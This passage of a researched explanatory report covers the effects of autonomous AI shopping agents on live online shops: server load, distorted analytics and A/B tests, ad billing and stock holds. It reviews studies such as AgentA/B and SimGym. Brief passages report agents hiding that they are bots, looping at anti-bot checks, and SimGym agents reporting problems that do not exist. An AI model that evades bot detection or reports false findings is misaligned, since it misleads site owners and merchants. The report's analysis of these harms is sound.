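# Running autonomous AI agents on live shopping websites: traffic load, distorted data, harm to users and the rules that apply

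## What happens at a shop when an AI agent visits

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly reads the state of a task, chooses an action and carries it out through other software. Through a web browser, an agent can use an online shop much as a person would, searching for products, opening their pages, filling a cart and placing an order. Researchers and companies now send agents to real shops to simulate customers before a redesign, test the agents' abilities or shop on a person's behalf.

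The shop's systems respond to an AI agent as they would to a customer, unless something marks the visitor as a program. They look up products, record clicks, display advertisements and sometimes set goods aside. One agent has very little effect, but a thousand may noticeably affect the shop's servers, statistics or stock.

### How an agent uses a browser

A chatbot with web search mostly retrieves pages and summarizes them. *GapLeak* (2026), a paper on the privacy risks of web agents, treats interaction as the difference, since an agent clicks buttons, fills in forms and submits data. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) likewise excludes programs that can fetch pages but cannot interact with them.

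The agent works in a loop that begins by capturing the current page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that work from screenshots, the page's underlying code, or the accessibility tree, which is an outline of buttons, links and labels that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. The choice affects the record of activity an agent leaves. An agent using screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button lower on the page, while one that reads the code may have that button in its input from the start.

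The program then sends its description of the page to the language model, along with the task and a record of the actions so far, and the model replies with the next action. *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which simulated shoppers choose from five actions: search, click a product, click a filter option, purchase and stop. A simulated shopper is an LLM agent that has an invented customer profile and a shopping goal but isn't shopping for a real person. The model also receives the profile at every step, so that a thrifty student and a well-paid engineer might choose differently from the same list of headphones.

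Browser-automation software such as Playwright or Selenium performs the chosen action, the page changes, and the loop starts again. Each step requires a full call to the language model (*Skim*, 2026). The loop ends when the agent judges the task complete or impossible, or when it reaches its step limit.

An AI agent's browser can load content that its model never receives. In Lu and colleagues' system, a script extracts product titles, prices, ratings and filters from a page the browser has already opened, and drops advertisements and banners. An advertisement can therefore load, and possibly count as displayed, without the model or a person seeing it.

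Agents also differ in where they run. Some start their own browser, some are extensions to the user's browser, and some appear as an overlay on the page. An extension works inside the user's existing session, so if the user is logged in to a shop, the shop will normally attribute the agent's clicks to the user's account.

Site owners have dealt with automated visitors for decades, but mostly with crawlers, which Google defines as programs that automatically discover and scan websites. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawler as fetching pages, following links and building an index, whereas an agent may submit forms and complete a task. Crawlers can burden a server and trigger some of the same counters as agents, but indexing doesn't require adding a product to a cart. On 20 March 2026, Google added a separate name to its documentation, Google-Agent,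 for agents on its infrastructure that navigate the web and act at a user's request.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a simulated shopper has to find a smart speaker under $40 with good reviews, one of the example tasks in *AGENT A/B*. Its session, one continuous visit from arrival to departure, begins when the browser requests the shop's home page. The shop's server gathers the content, usually from a database, and sends it with images and scripts. The server can log the visitor's network address, the time, and the headers, which are short text fields describing the browser. Scripts in the page can log far more. Kang and colleagues built a test site that records clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movements to the millisecond.

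Ordinary shops keep coarser records, called analytics events. Shopify, whose software runs many merchants' online shops, has one event that fires on every page load. Shopify's *Standard events* lists others for searching, filtering or sorting a list, viewing a product and changing the cart. Events like these feed a shop's statistics, including the conversion rate, the share of sessions that end in a purchase. A simulated shopper that browses and leaves without buying slightly lowers that rate.

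Analytics services try to exclude automated visits from their counts. According to Google's *Known bot-traffic exclusion*, Google Analytics automatically excludes visits from known bots, and the site owner cannot see how many it excluded. An agent that drives an ordinary Chrome browser and isn't on any list of known bots will probably be counted as a person.

The shop may also include the agent in an experiment. Many shops run A/B tests, which show visitors one of two page versions at random and compare what they do. Optimizely sells software for such tests. Its *Filter bot and spider traffic from results* explains that on web pages the software assigns every visitor, including bots, to a version and serves that version. The software filters out bots only later, when it counts results, and it removes only visitors whose browser sends a name that matches an industry list of bots and spiders.

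The agent now searches for a smart speaker, and the shop's search engine has to run the query. A shop can often save work by caching, which means storing a result and reusing it when another visitor makes the same search, but this doesn't work for personalized results. Google Cloud's *About user events*, a guide to a search and recommendation service for retailers, advises against caching search results in shops that want to personalize them. In such a shop, an agent's search takes about as much computing as a customer's, and the shop may have to compute the list again when the agent applies a price filter.

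The results page usually carries advertisements too. Amazon's *Sponsored ads* describes paid listings on the store's home page, in and around search results, and on product pages. For most of these, the advertiser, often the product's seller, pays when a shopper clicks. One format can also bill per thousand viewable impressions, or times the advertisement was in view. An agent looking for a cheap speaker has no reason to avoid a sponsored one. If it clicks, the advertiser pays for a visitor who was never going to buy, unless the advertising system identifies the click as invalid traffic, the industry's term for views and clicks that should not be counted or billed.

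When an agent opens a product page, the shop records the view in the logs it uses to generate recommendations. Google Cloud's service treats searches, product-page views, additions to the cart and purchases as signals of popularity. It also links each visitor's events so that its models can learn which product people choose after a given search. An agent simulating a shopper produces the same kind of linked events. Google Cloud tells retailers to leave out synthetic data because it makes the models worse and often causes training to fail, but retailers can do this only if they can tell which events are synthetic.

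In many shops, putting the speaker in the cart changes nothing for other customers. Adobe's shop software, for instance, reserves stock when a customer places an order, as Adobe's *Reservations* explains. The software company commercetools offers a stricter option, generally available since 4 June 2026 (commercetools, 2026), which reserves an item as soon as it enters a cart and reduces the quantity available to others. The hold can last from one minute to 31 days. commercetools' *Reserve stock on Cart* gives an example with ten units in stock and a 30-minute hold. At those settings, ten simulated shoppers with one unit each would make the product unavailable to everyone else for half an hour, even if all ten left the site immediately.

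Shops can record checkout in more detail. Shopify's *Standard Events*, a second reference page with almost the same title, lists one event for starting checkout, one each for submitting contact details, address, shipping choice and payment information, and one for completing the purchase. An agent that stops just before the last click therefore looks, in the shop's records, like a customer who nearly bought something and gave up.

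An AI agent affects a shop most when it clicks "Place Order". In the current version of the block-based checkout in WooCommerce, which is shop software for WordPress sites, a new customer's click on that button creates the order record. If the shop manages stock, the software can then hold the goods while it waits for payment. A failed payment or a cancellation returns the stock, and the software can cancel unpaid orders automatically after a time limit, but until then a real customer may find the item sold out. If the agent pays, stock goes down and the order moves to a status that WooCommerce's *Order Statuses* describes as the warehouse's cue to ship. The shop owner gets an email about the new order, and someone packs the goods for a simulated shopper.

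These effects occur only on a live site, meaning a website in commercial use with real customers, sellers and stock. Researchers can avoid them by using a sandbox, a copy or imitation of a website that they run themselves, where actions have no outside effect. One example is WebArena, a collection of realistic practice websites that *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) cites as an environment for studying agents. Sandboxes are less realistic than live sites, however. Lu and colleagues object that such environments are simulated or built from templates and mostly measure whether an agent completes a task, which is of limited use to a designer who wants to compare two versions of a real page.

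### Who has agreed to the visit

The same software can visit a shop under different arrangements, and the shop's computers may not detect the difference. The arrangement matters a good deal for harm because an owner who knows about a visit can prepare for it.

Some simulated shoppers come at the owner's request or with the owner's help, as in the AgentA/B system of Lu and colleagues. Shopify sells a similar service, *SimGym*, to its merchants. The shop owner starts a simulation from the shop's control panel, and AI shoppers browse the store and add items to their carts. They can visit the live design, an unpublished draft or both, and the version with the higher add-to-cart rate wins. Shopify builds these shoppers from the shop's own visitor logs, according to the abstract of *SimGym*. An owner who requests or helps with a simulation can choose a quiet hour, exclude the sessions from the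 statistics and warn the warehouse.

Other operators test or train agents on sites they don't own, without any agreement with the owner. Live sites are attractive because no imitation has the variety of real shops, and *Skim* calls operating on the live web the defining feature of a web agent. But the shop's staff don't know which sessions to disregard, or whom to call if something goes wrong. Training adds to the problem because it tends to repeat similar tasks many times.

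A delegated shopping agent browses or buys on the instructions of a real customer. Perplexity's Comet browser can do this, as can Google's agents, which visit under the name Google-Agent. Because a real person wants to buy, an order is normally a genuine sale, though the shop may not have agreed to the agent's visit. The session record is also harder to interpret than a simulated shopper's, because it combines a customer's real need, such as for a speaker, with a route through the shop that the program at least partly chose.

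A site owner's consent to a test does not always cover everyone who sells on the site. A small merchant that runs a simulation on its own shop is both owner and seller. But a marketplace such as Amazon also lists goods from independent sellers, and the platform's consent does not mean that they have agreed to the test.

### Who can be affected

The platform, the company that operates the site, pays for the servers and relies on the site's records. Marro and colleagues note that even beneficial tools can overwhelm websites when people deploy them at scale. Sellers have their stock, their place in the rankings and their packing costs at stake. Advertisers, who are often sellers too, may pay for attention that comes from a program. Other shoppers can run into slow pages, goods that only appear to be sold out, and recommendations that reflect what agents clicked on. Researchers are affected indirectly.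 Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use shopping records to study how people choose, and they may be unable to tell which shoppers were programs.

The table lists harms that each step could cause if enough simulated shoppers visited a live site and were not effectively filtered out. If the visitor were a delegated shopping agent instead, the order in the last row would usually be real.

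| Step | What it sets off at the site | Harm it could cause | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Page and database requests, a page-view event, assignment to running A/B tests | Slower pages, inflated visitor counts, misleading test results | Platform, other shoppers, researchers |
| Search | A search query, a log entry, views of sponsored listings | Server load, false signs of demand, advertisement views with no human viewer | Platform, sellers, advertisers |
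| Filter or sort | A new product list, another event | Further load, a false picture of which filters customers use | Platform, researchers |
| Click on a sponsored listing | A charge to the advertiser | Advertising money spent on a visitor who will not buy | Advertisers |
| Product page | A product-view event, an entry in the recommendation logs, more advertisements | Skewed popularity rankings and recommendations | Sellers, other shoppers, researchers |
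| Cart | A cart event and, in some shops, a stock reservation | Goods unavailable to real customers, false signs of interest | Sellers, other shoppers |
| Checkout without an order | Events for contact details, address, shipping and payment information | A false record of abandoned purchases, a lower conversion rate | Platform, sellers |
| Order | An order record, a hold on or reduction of stock, emails, a cue to ship | Lost sales, wasted packing and shipping, refunds, false sales figures | Sellers, other shoppers, platform |

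## Studies that sent simulated shoppers to real shops

The harm a study does depends on how many agents it sends, how far they go towards placing an order and what the shop does with their records afterwards. Published studies differ widely on all three. One sent 1,000 agents to Amazon.com, while Shopify can run 400,000 simulated sessions a day across its merchants' shops. The quality of the results matters too, because harm to other people is harder to justify when the operators learn little.

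### A thousand agents on Amazon

Companies simulate customers mainly because tests on real ones are slow. Lu and colleagues, who built the AgentA/B system, interviewed six people who routinely managed A/B tests with over a million users. Going from an idea to a decision typically took from three months to more than a year. Teams competed for visitors and had to wait if another test affected the same part of the page. Many experiments failed, often with little chance of a second try. With agents, a team could try a design before requesting any real visitors.

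The team's case study, published as an extended abstract at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, examined the panel of filters to the left of Amazon's search results. The existing panel shows every filter option, while the new version hid any that scored below 80% for similarity to the customer's search. The researchers had permission to alter the panel. Eight of the twelve authors worked at Amazon, and the two lead authors, from Northeastern University and Pennsylvania State University, did the work as interns there.

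Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, wrote 100,000 customer profiles, or personas. For each one, the system drew an age, gender and income from a distribution matching real online shoppers, then showed the model an earlier persona as a style example. One persona is Marcus, a 35-year-old freelance graphic designer in Austin who earns $70,000 a year, reads reviews carefully and likes bold streetwear.

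The team picked 1,000 personas at random and gave 500 agents the existing panel and 500 the new one. The agents ran on software from *UXAgent* (2025), an earlier system that some of the same researchers built for simulated usability tests. Sixteen machines each controlled a Chrome browser without a visible window, and no session could exceed 20 actions. The language model cost about $2,925 for the whole experiment, or roughly $3 a session. Lu and colleagues put the cost of a human participant in a typical industry usability study at $100.

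In parallel, the team tested the same change on 2 million real customers. The table gives averages per session.

| | People, existing panel (1 million) | Agents, existing panel (500) | Agents, reduced panel (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Clicks on products | 6.96 | 1.87 | 2.09 |
| Clicks on filters | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 | 6.60 |
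| Spending | not reported | $55.14 | $60.99 |

People searched more than four times as often as the agents and looked at far more products, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents explored less. With the existing panel, the agents made about 30% more purchases per session than people did and clicked on filters about 75% more often. The researchers describe the purchase rates as comparable and the filter use as similar, which seems generous, especially for filter use, since the experiment was about filters.

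### Checking the headline result

Lu and colleagues report that agents with the reduced panel made significantly more purchases, 414 against 403 (their table implies 403, but their text has 404). They give a chi-squared statistic of 5.51, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the panel made no difference, and a p-value of 0.03, which is the probability of a departure at least that large under the same assumption. These two figures don't quite match, because a chi-squared of 5.51 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 in a test of this kind. More seriously, neither figure fits the purchase counts.

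In both groups, the shares of agents that purchased and that stopped without purchasing add up to 1, so each agent bought at most once. The whole result therefore fits in a small table:

| | Bought | Did not buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing panel | 403 | 97 | 500 |
| Reduced panel | 414 | 86 | 500 |
| Both | 817 | 183 | 1,000 |

If the panel made no difference, one would expect half of the 817 purchases in each group, or 408.5, and likewise 91.5 agents in each group that did not buy. Each of the four observed counts is 5.5 away from its expected value. The standard test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

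χ² = 2 × (5.5² ÷ 408.5) + 2 × (5.5² ÷ 91.5) ≈ 0.15 + 0.66 = 0.81

The p-value is then about 0.37, or 0.41 with a chi-squared of 0.67 if the count is 404 purchases instead of 403. If the two panels were equally good, more than a third of such experiments would show a gap at least this large. A chi-squared of 5.51 would require about 431 purchases with the reduced panel, and even the conventional threshold of 0.05 would require 427. A more complex test, such as one that adjusted for the personas' age and income, could give a different result, but Lu and colleagues don't describe one.

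On these counts, the experiment did not detect an effect of the new panel on purchases, though there may still be one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points fewer purchases to 7 points more. A study would need about 4,800 agents per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.2 points, the size of the gap here. That is almost ten times as many as the team used, and would raise the model costs to roughly $28,000. Small design changes usually have small effects, so researchers who want reliable answers have a reason to send much more traffic.

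The comparison with real customers is hard to check because Lu and colleagues publish human figures only for the existing panel. They say that the agents' results pointed in the same direction as the test on 2 million people, but there was about a 50% chance of this even if the difference between the groups of agents was mostly noise. They also report, without significance tests, that agents playing older and male customers spent more with the reduced panel, while those playing younger customers spent less.

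Shopify makes a related criticism in its first paper on SimGym, its competing system. It argues that AgentA/B was evaluated on how well its agents behave like shoppers, which doesn't show that they can predict how real customers will respond to a change.

### Profiles built from real clicks

Shopify could test such predictions because its software records what customers do in many shops. SimGym builds agents from those records. It sorts a shop's past sessions into five clusters, based on measures such as duration, number of searches, products viewed and cart value. A language model lists the kinds of product viewed in each cluster. The system then scores past buyers on five traits: price sensitivity, depth of exploration, and interest in luxury, performance and ethical production. Someone who looks at expensive products but buys ones at less than half the price counts as a budget shopper.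 Each agent receives a set of traits and a product to look for, both from the same cluster.

Shopify's first paper covers 20 shops, across 12 countries, that had switched to a new visual design. The researchers measured how the switch changed the add-to-cart rate, the share of sessions in which a customer puts something in the cart. They left out shops where a promotion, a price change or the season might explain the change. Then they sent 600 agents to each shop to try both designs. The agents' add-to-cart rate moved in the same direction as the customers' in 69% of shops, averaged over two runs. That is close to 14 of the 20 shops. Guessing by coin flip would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time, so the evidence from this study alone is fairly weak.

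The second study is more convincing. Shopify used A/B tests from 50 shops in 16 countries and let the agents see screenshots as well as a text outline of each page. The predicted direction of change matched the observed one in 77% of shops (95% confidence interval 66% to 87%), clearly better than chance. The correlation between the predicted and observed changes was 0.55, so the predictions account for about 30% of the variation between shops. Simulating one shop took about five minutes.

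Even so, a merchant who followed the agents' results would choose the worse design about one time in four. The error rate could be higher in an ordinary shop, because Shopify selected shops with plenty of traffic and substantial differences between the two designs. The comparison also covers only one cluster of visitors, the "skimmers", who made up 26% of sessions, and it measures additions to the cart, which don't always lead to sales.

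The profiles were essential. When Shopify gave agents a product and instructions on when to buy but no traits, the direction matched in only 44% of shops. Agents with traits but no memory of their earlier steps did no better, at 42%, and often repeated the same steps. In the 20-shop study, agreement fell from 69% to 62% when Shopify used profiles from similar shops instead of the shop's own.

AgentA/B, by contrast, used a language model to generate personas from demographic statistics. Nobody has compared the two kinds of persona directly on Amazon, but Shopify's results give some reason to doubt that invented personas can predict customers' reactions. They also suggest that outsiders without a shop's click records will struggle to run the most useful simulations. Researchers who need these records must ask the platform for them, and can arrange the agents' visits at the same time.

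### Orders and records

More than 80% of AgentA/B's simulated shoppers made a purchase. In Shopify's 50 shops, real visitors put something in the cart in only about 8.5% of sessions, judging by Shopify's figures for each cluster. Because simulated shoppers buy so readily, it matters a good deal what an agent's "purchase" actually did.

Lu and colleagues don't say whether their agents placed orders. They define the purchase action as completing the purchase of the selected item, but they also give reaching a purchase page as an example of successfully finishing a task, and their list of permitted steps ends with "cart actions". Judging by the costs, the agents seem to have stopped before paying. Buying everything would have cost about $47,000 to $58,000, depending on whether the spending averages include agents that bought nothing, and the only expense in the paper is $2,925 for the language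 model. If the agents did place orders, someone presumably had to cancel them or return the goods.

The researchers could alter the page, which suggests that Amazon approved the study. Amazon could therefore have removed the 1,000 sessions from its logs and kept the agents out of other A/B tests on the site, but Lu and colleagues don't report that it did either. They also don't discuss the independent sellers whose products the agents may have viewed or "bought". They call this kind of testing "risk-free", apparently because it spares customers an untested design.

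The paper doesn't mention an ethics review either. The six interviewees consented to being recorded, but the paper gives no information about consent from the 2 million customers in the parallel test. Ethics boards mostly consider research on human participants, so the simulated-shopper part of the study may not have seemed to need a review. A board that looked only for risks to participants could also miss a cost to sellers.

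Shopify's second paper says that agents "should be clearly separated from real user traffic" to protect merchants' statistics, the records of which advertisements led to sales, and the training of recommendation systems. It doesn't explain how SimGym separates them, and the first paper doesn't address the question. A Shopify engineering article says that the agents browse in "a contained environment" but doesn't explain what that means.

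Shopify's help page doesn't say whether visits by SimGym's agents appear in a merchant's statistics. It does say that a password-protected shop can't use SimGym, which suggests that the agents come in through the public site. SimGym's listing in Shopify's app store shows that it requests access to information about cookies and conversion-tracking pixels, the small pieces of code that report sales to advertising companies. SimGym might use this access to keep agents out of advertising data, but the listing doesn't say so.

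Shopify should be able to recognize its own agents, since it controls both the simulation and the shop software. Outside services that a merchant may also use, such as Google Analytics or an advertising company's tracking code, are harder to protect because they collect data separately and would need their own way to identify the agents.

SimGym's scale makes a good filter more important. Shopify runs up to 2,000 browsers at once, and each agent usually takes 10 to 13 steps. SimGym runs 400,000 sessions a day, so it matches the total for the whole Amazon experiment in under four minutes, though it spreads them over many shops. The app launched on 8 December 2025 and is still a research preview, but Shopify has since opened it to all eligible merchants without a waiting list.

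Merchants have given the app mixed reviews, with an average rating of 2.8 out of 5 from 43 reviews on Shopify's app store in November 2026. Reviewers may not be typical users, but several complain that the agents report problems that don't exist. A merchant in Spain wrote that the agents reported working drop-down menus as broken, and one in Sweden wrote that they took an available version of a product to be out of stock. When a Japanese merchant made a similar complaint, Shopify replied that it was working to reduce false findings.

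### Testing agents on other people's sites

Researchers can do some of their agent testing in a sandbox instead of on other companies' sites. *UXAgent* used a practice shop from WebArena for its main evaluation, which therefore required no visits to real shops. Of the 60 agents told to buy a jacket there, 45 bought one. Five specialists in user research then watched replays of the sessions and questioned the agents through a chat window. On average, they rated the data 3 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. Most of them noticed that agents with non-binary personas bought less often. One specialist thought a gap in the shop's range might explain this, after finding that one such agent had searched for a unisex jacket, opened the page of a women's jacket and left without buying. The team also ran the system on Amazon.com and Google Flights to show that it could handle complex live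 sites.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing agents, make heavier use of live sites. *WebVoyager* (2024) took its tasks from 15 popular websites, including Amazon, Apple and Booking, according to *OpenWebVoyager* (2024), a later project that builds on it. A newer benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Its creators, Xue, Qi and colleagues, found in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) that leading agents did far worse on it than their published WebVoyager scores had suggested. The narrower test had made the agents look more capable than they were, which is a good argument for testing on a wide range of real sites.

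Neither benchmark's abstract mentions permission from the site owners, though an abstract would probably leave that out. Researchers might have practical reasons not to ask. Separate agreements with 136 companies would take a lot of work, and any company could refuse. Staff who knew which visits were tests might also treat them differently, which would make the benchmark less useful.

Each benchmark run makes only a few visits to each site, but other teams repeat the tests whenever they want to compare new models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on several benchmarks, ran 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web with 12 language models. If each evaluation covered all 300 tasks, that makes 6,600 attempts, or about 49 per site on average. This is very little traffic for a large shop, and many of the tasks may not involve shopping, but these attempts come from only one project.

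Training adds to this traffic. *OpenWebVoyager* trained an agent on 48 websites, including the 15 from WebVoyager, through repeated rounds in which the agent explored, received feedback and improved. A site owner would struggle to work out how much traffic these projects generate in total, since each laboratory knows only its own visits.

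## When agent traffic slows or overloads a site

A site slows down when requests reach its servers almost as fast as the servers can answer them. The load from agents depends on how many run at once, how often each one acts and how many server requests each action causes. The total number of sessions matters much less. For example, a small shop's site could probably handle a thousand simulated shoppers over a month without anyone noticing, but it might go offline if they all arrived together.

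An agent has to wait for its language model's reply before each step, which limits its pace. The best large-scale evidence on pace comes from search rather than shopping. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. Within a session, 56% of requests came within ten seconds of the previous one, and 89% within a minute.

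Opening a product page can trigger dozens of requests, but most are for images, scripts and style files that rarely change. Only a few need the shop's own software and database. Scrolling or taking a screenshot may not trigger any requests.

### Why searches and checkout cost more

A server needs few computing resources to send out a stored page. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain how this works at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. When readers keep requesting an article, the data center nearest to them keeps a copy. If nobody has opened the article for a while, the next request has to travel to a core data center, which uses much more computing resources to look up the page and send it back.

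A shop can treat the page of a popular product in the same way. Search results are harder to store, even without personalization, because visitors can phrase their searches in many ways. Checkout pages are harder still, because the server can't reuse its work for the next customer. It has to check the current stock and price, work out tax and delivery for one customer's cart and address, and perhaps contact a payment company.

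Agents may also benefit less from stored search results than people do. For *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave three sets of test questions to small, openly available search agents and recorded every query. On one set, agents repeated exact queries within a session 5% of the time, compared with 12% for people. In the DeepResearchGym logs, the 100 most common queries accounted for 1.5% of requests, so storing the answers to popular queries would have saved little work. A system that recognized near-equivalent queries might save more work, since Pezzuti and colleagues found that queries arising from the same question overlapped by 35% to 83% in their wording.

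### Estimating the delay

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of how much agents slow a site. If a server can handle μ requests a second and λ arrive, then:

mean response time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

The response time includes both waiting and processing. In this model, the average number of requests waiting or in progress is λ ÷ (μ − λ). Under Little's law, a general result about queues, this number equals the arrival rate, λ, multiplied by the average response time. Dividing by λ gives the formula for the average response time, 1 ÷ (μ − λ).

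In the model, one server processes requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and nobody gives up waiting. Processing times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. On average, the server must be able to process requests faster than they arrive, or the queue grows without limit.

Suppose a shop can serve 50 dynamic requests (those that need fresh computation) a second and gets 35 from people. The mean response time is 1 ÷ (50 − 35) seconds, or about 67 milliseconds. A research team then sends sixteen agents. If each acts every ten seconds and each action causes three dynamic requests, they add 4.8 requests a second. The mean rises to 1 ÷ (50 − 39.8) seconds, or about 98 milliseconds. A 14% increase in traffic has raised the mean response time by 47%, although few customers would notice the extra 31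 milliseconds.

The delay grows much faster as the spare capacity runs out:

| Agents at once | Dynamic requests per second, including 35 from people | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 67 ms |
| 4 | 36.2 | 72 ms |
| 16 | 39.8 | 98 ms |
| 40 | 47 | 333 ms |
| 49 | 49.7 | 3.3 seconds |
| 50 or more | 50 or more | No stable average |

A thousand agents would try to send 300 requests a second, six times what the shop can handle. But an agent waits for a page before it acts again, so the agents would slow down as the site did. If customers kept sending 35 requests a second and shared a queue with the agents, each agent could act only about once every 200 seconds. Customers would be delayed too, and most would presumably leave.

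When the agents run can matter as much as how many there are. At night, when people send only 10 requests a second, the sixteen agents would raise the mean response time from 25 to 28 milliseconds. During a sale, when people send 45 requests a second, the agents would raise it from 200 milliseconds to 5 seconds.

Delays at real shops can be shorter or longer than this. Many shops spread requests over several servers, so a request waits only when all of them are busy. If ten servers shared the same total capacity, each taking 200 milliseconds per request on average, the sixteen agents would raise the mean response time from about 215 to 239 milliseconds, or 11%. Some shops also rent extra servers automatically when traffic rises, which reduces the delay but raises their bill. But the requests from one action arrive in a burst, and agents that start at the same moment may stay roughly in step.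 Bursts make the queue longer than the formula predicts.

### Amazon and smaller shops

The sixteen agents in the example match the sixteen browsers that Lu and colleagues ran on Amazon. Their thousand agents took about 6,300 actions. In the parallel test, the million customers with the existing filter panel took about 16 million, roughly 2,500 times as many, and they were only part of Amazon's traffic. At one action every ten seconds, the sixteen browsers would have finished the whole experiment in about 66 minutes. This load is very unlikely to have slowed Amazon down.

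Shopify's simulations are more concentrated. Shopify used 600 agents per shop in its first study and reported a simulation time of five minutes per shop in its second. If 600 agents each took 10 to 13 steps within five minutes, the shop would receive 20 to 26 actions a second. At three dynamic requests per action, that is 60 to 78 requests a second, more than the entire capacity of the shop in the example. Shopify can plan for this traffic because it hosts its merchants' shops. If a team sent the same agents to an independent shop, the owner would have to handle the load.

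### Long searches and retries

Averages are a poor guide to the load agents create, because a few sessions can run far longer than the rest. In tests by Pezzuti and colleagues, the average number of search rounds per question ranged from 0.05 to 2.15, depending on the agent and the questions, but the longest run lasted 186 rounds. People typically give up after rewording a search two or three times. The agents often alternated between a substantially new query and one they had already tried.

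A team could multiply its agent's traffic just by changing models. Given the same 7,405 questions and the same search engine, an agent made 284 searches with a 3-billion-parameter model and about 21,700 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Both models are very small by current standards, and the tests didn't involve shopping, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to shopping sites.

Ning and colleagues found frequent repetition among real users' agents too. Of the agents' follow-up searches, 32% were nearly identical to the previous search, and these repeats returned mostly the same documents. They came after a median of 6 seconds, compared with 14 seconds when the agent moved to a different aspect of the topic. In fact-finding sessions, the share of repeats reached 43% by the ninth step. The logs don't record whether the agents succeeded, so some of the repeats may have been deliberate checks.

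Agents can also generate more traffic when they fail. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted a median of 64 browser calls when one model completed an everyday online task and 120 when it failed. Many failed runs got stuck in retry loops, including at anti-bot checks. Some of the calls only reread a page that was already open, so the server's load need not double. But a shop that blocks an agent may get more requests before the agent gives up. The limit of 20 actions per session in Lu and colleagues' experiment would have cut off the longest loops.

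### Overloads caused by crawlers

The clearest measurements of overload concern crawlers, not shopping agents. Mueller and colleagues report that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikimedia grew by 50% from January 2024, largely because of programs gathering images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, which reaches the core data centers. By these figures, a bot's page view caused at least 3.4 times as much of this traffic as a person's. Crawlers cause more of it because they also fetch obscure articles that no nearby data center has stored, while people tend to read the same popular ones.

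The steady traffic left less spare capacity for sudden surges. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the site could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Engineers fixed the problem by rerouting traffic. An online shop could face a similar problem if a sale began while agents were using its spare capacity.

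HaeB, a team member at *The Signpost*, the Wikipedia community newspaper that republished the article, did not put all the blame on the crawlers, pointing out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade. Wikimedia staff replied that bots also scraped material available in bulk. Wikimedia's updated rules ask bots to make at most two simultaneous requests for media files, far fewer than sixteen browsers could make.

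Many open-source projects' websites are also struggling under aggressive AI crawlers, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). Some companies have tried lawsuits, but the article says these are not a practical option for such smaller organizations.

Shopping agents could put a lighter or heavier load on a site than these crawlers do, and the Wikimedia figures don't measure it. An agent looking for one product opens far fewer pages than a crawler trying to copy a site. But it spends more of its visit on searches and carts, and its browser normally runs each page's scripts, which can trigger further requests. Only a fraction of Wikimedia's resource-intensive traffic appeared to run scripts.

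### How much agent traffic shops get

Most estimates of agent traffic come from companies that sell bot protection and so have a commercial reason to make the problem sound serious. Even so, their figures suggest that agents made up a very small part of traffic to online shops in 2025.

Akamai's *Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026) covers retail, travel and hospitality sites from July to December 2025. Crawlers collecting training data made up 71% of the AI-bot activity Akamai identified on these sites, while AI agents made up less than 0.5%. Akamai's regional totals suggest that agents accounted for at most about 500 million detections in those six months, or roughly 30 a second across all its customers in these industries. A detection may not correspond to exactly one request, but this is little traffic for so many sites.

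Akamai may have missed many agents, especially ones that look like ordinary browsers. DataDome, which also sells bot protection, found that 80% of AI agents don't declare themselves properly, according to PPC Land's *AI bots crawl retail sites 198x more than Google, new report warns*. Even if Akamai had missed four agents for every one it counted, agents would have made up less than 3% of its AI-bot detections.

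However, agent traffic is growing very quickly. Edwards (2026), in *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*, cites figures from HUMAN, another bot-protection company, showing that agent traffic rose by 7,851% in 2025, or nearly 80-fold, while AI-driven traffic as a whole almost tripled. About 2.3% of agent activity took place on checkout pages. Edwards describes this checkout activity as autonomous transactions, but an agent can open a checkout page without buying anything.

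The 80-fold growth began from a very low base. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of HUMAN's research, describes agent traffic as still a tiny percentage of the total. A HUMAN spokesperson gave a figure of about 2% in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, but it's unclear whether this meant 2% of all traffic or only of AI-driven traffic. These numbers are about a year old, so agents are probably more common now.

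Adobe (2026) found that AI-driven visits to retail sites rose by 138% in the year to May 2026. This widely reported figure covers people who reach a shop through an AI assistant and then browse for themselves, so it doesn't measure how many agents visit.

### Could agents reduce the load?

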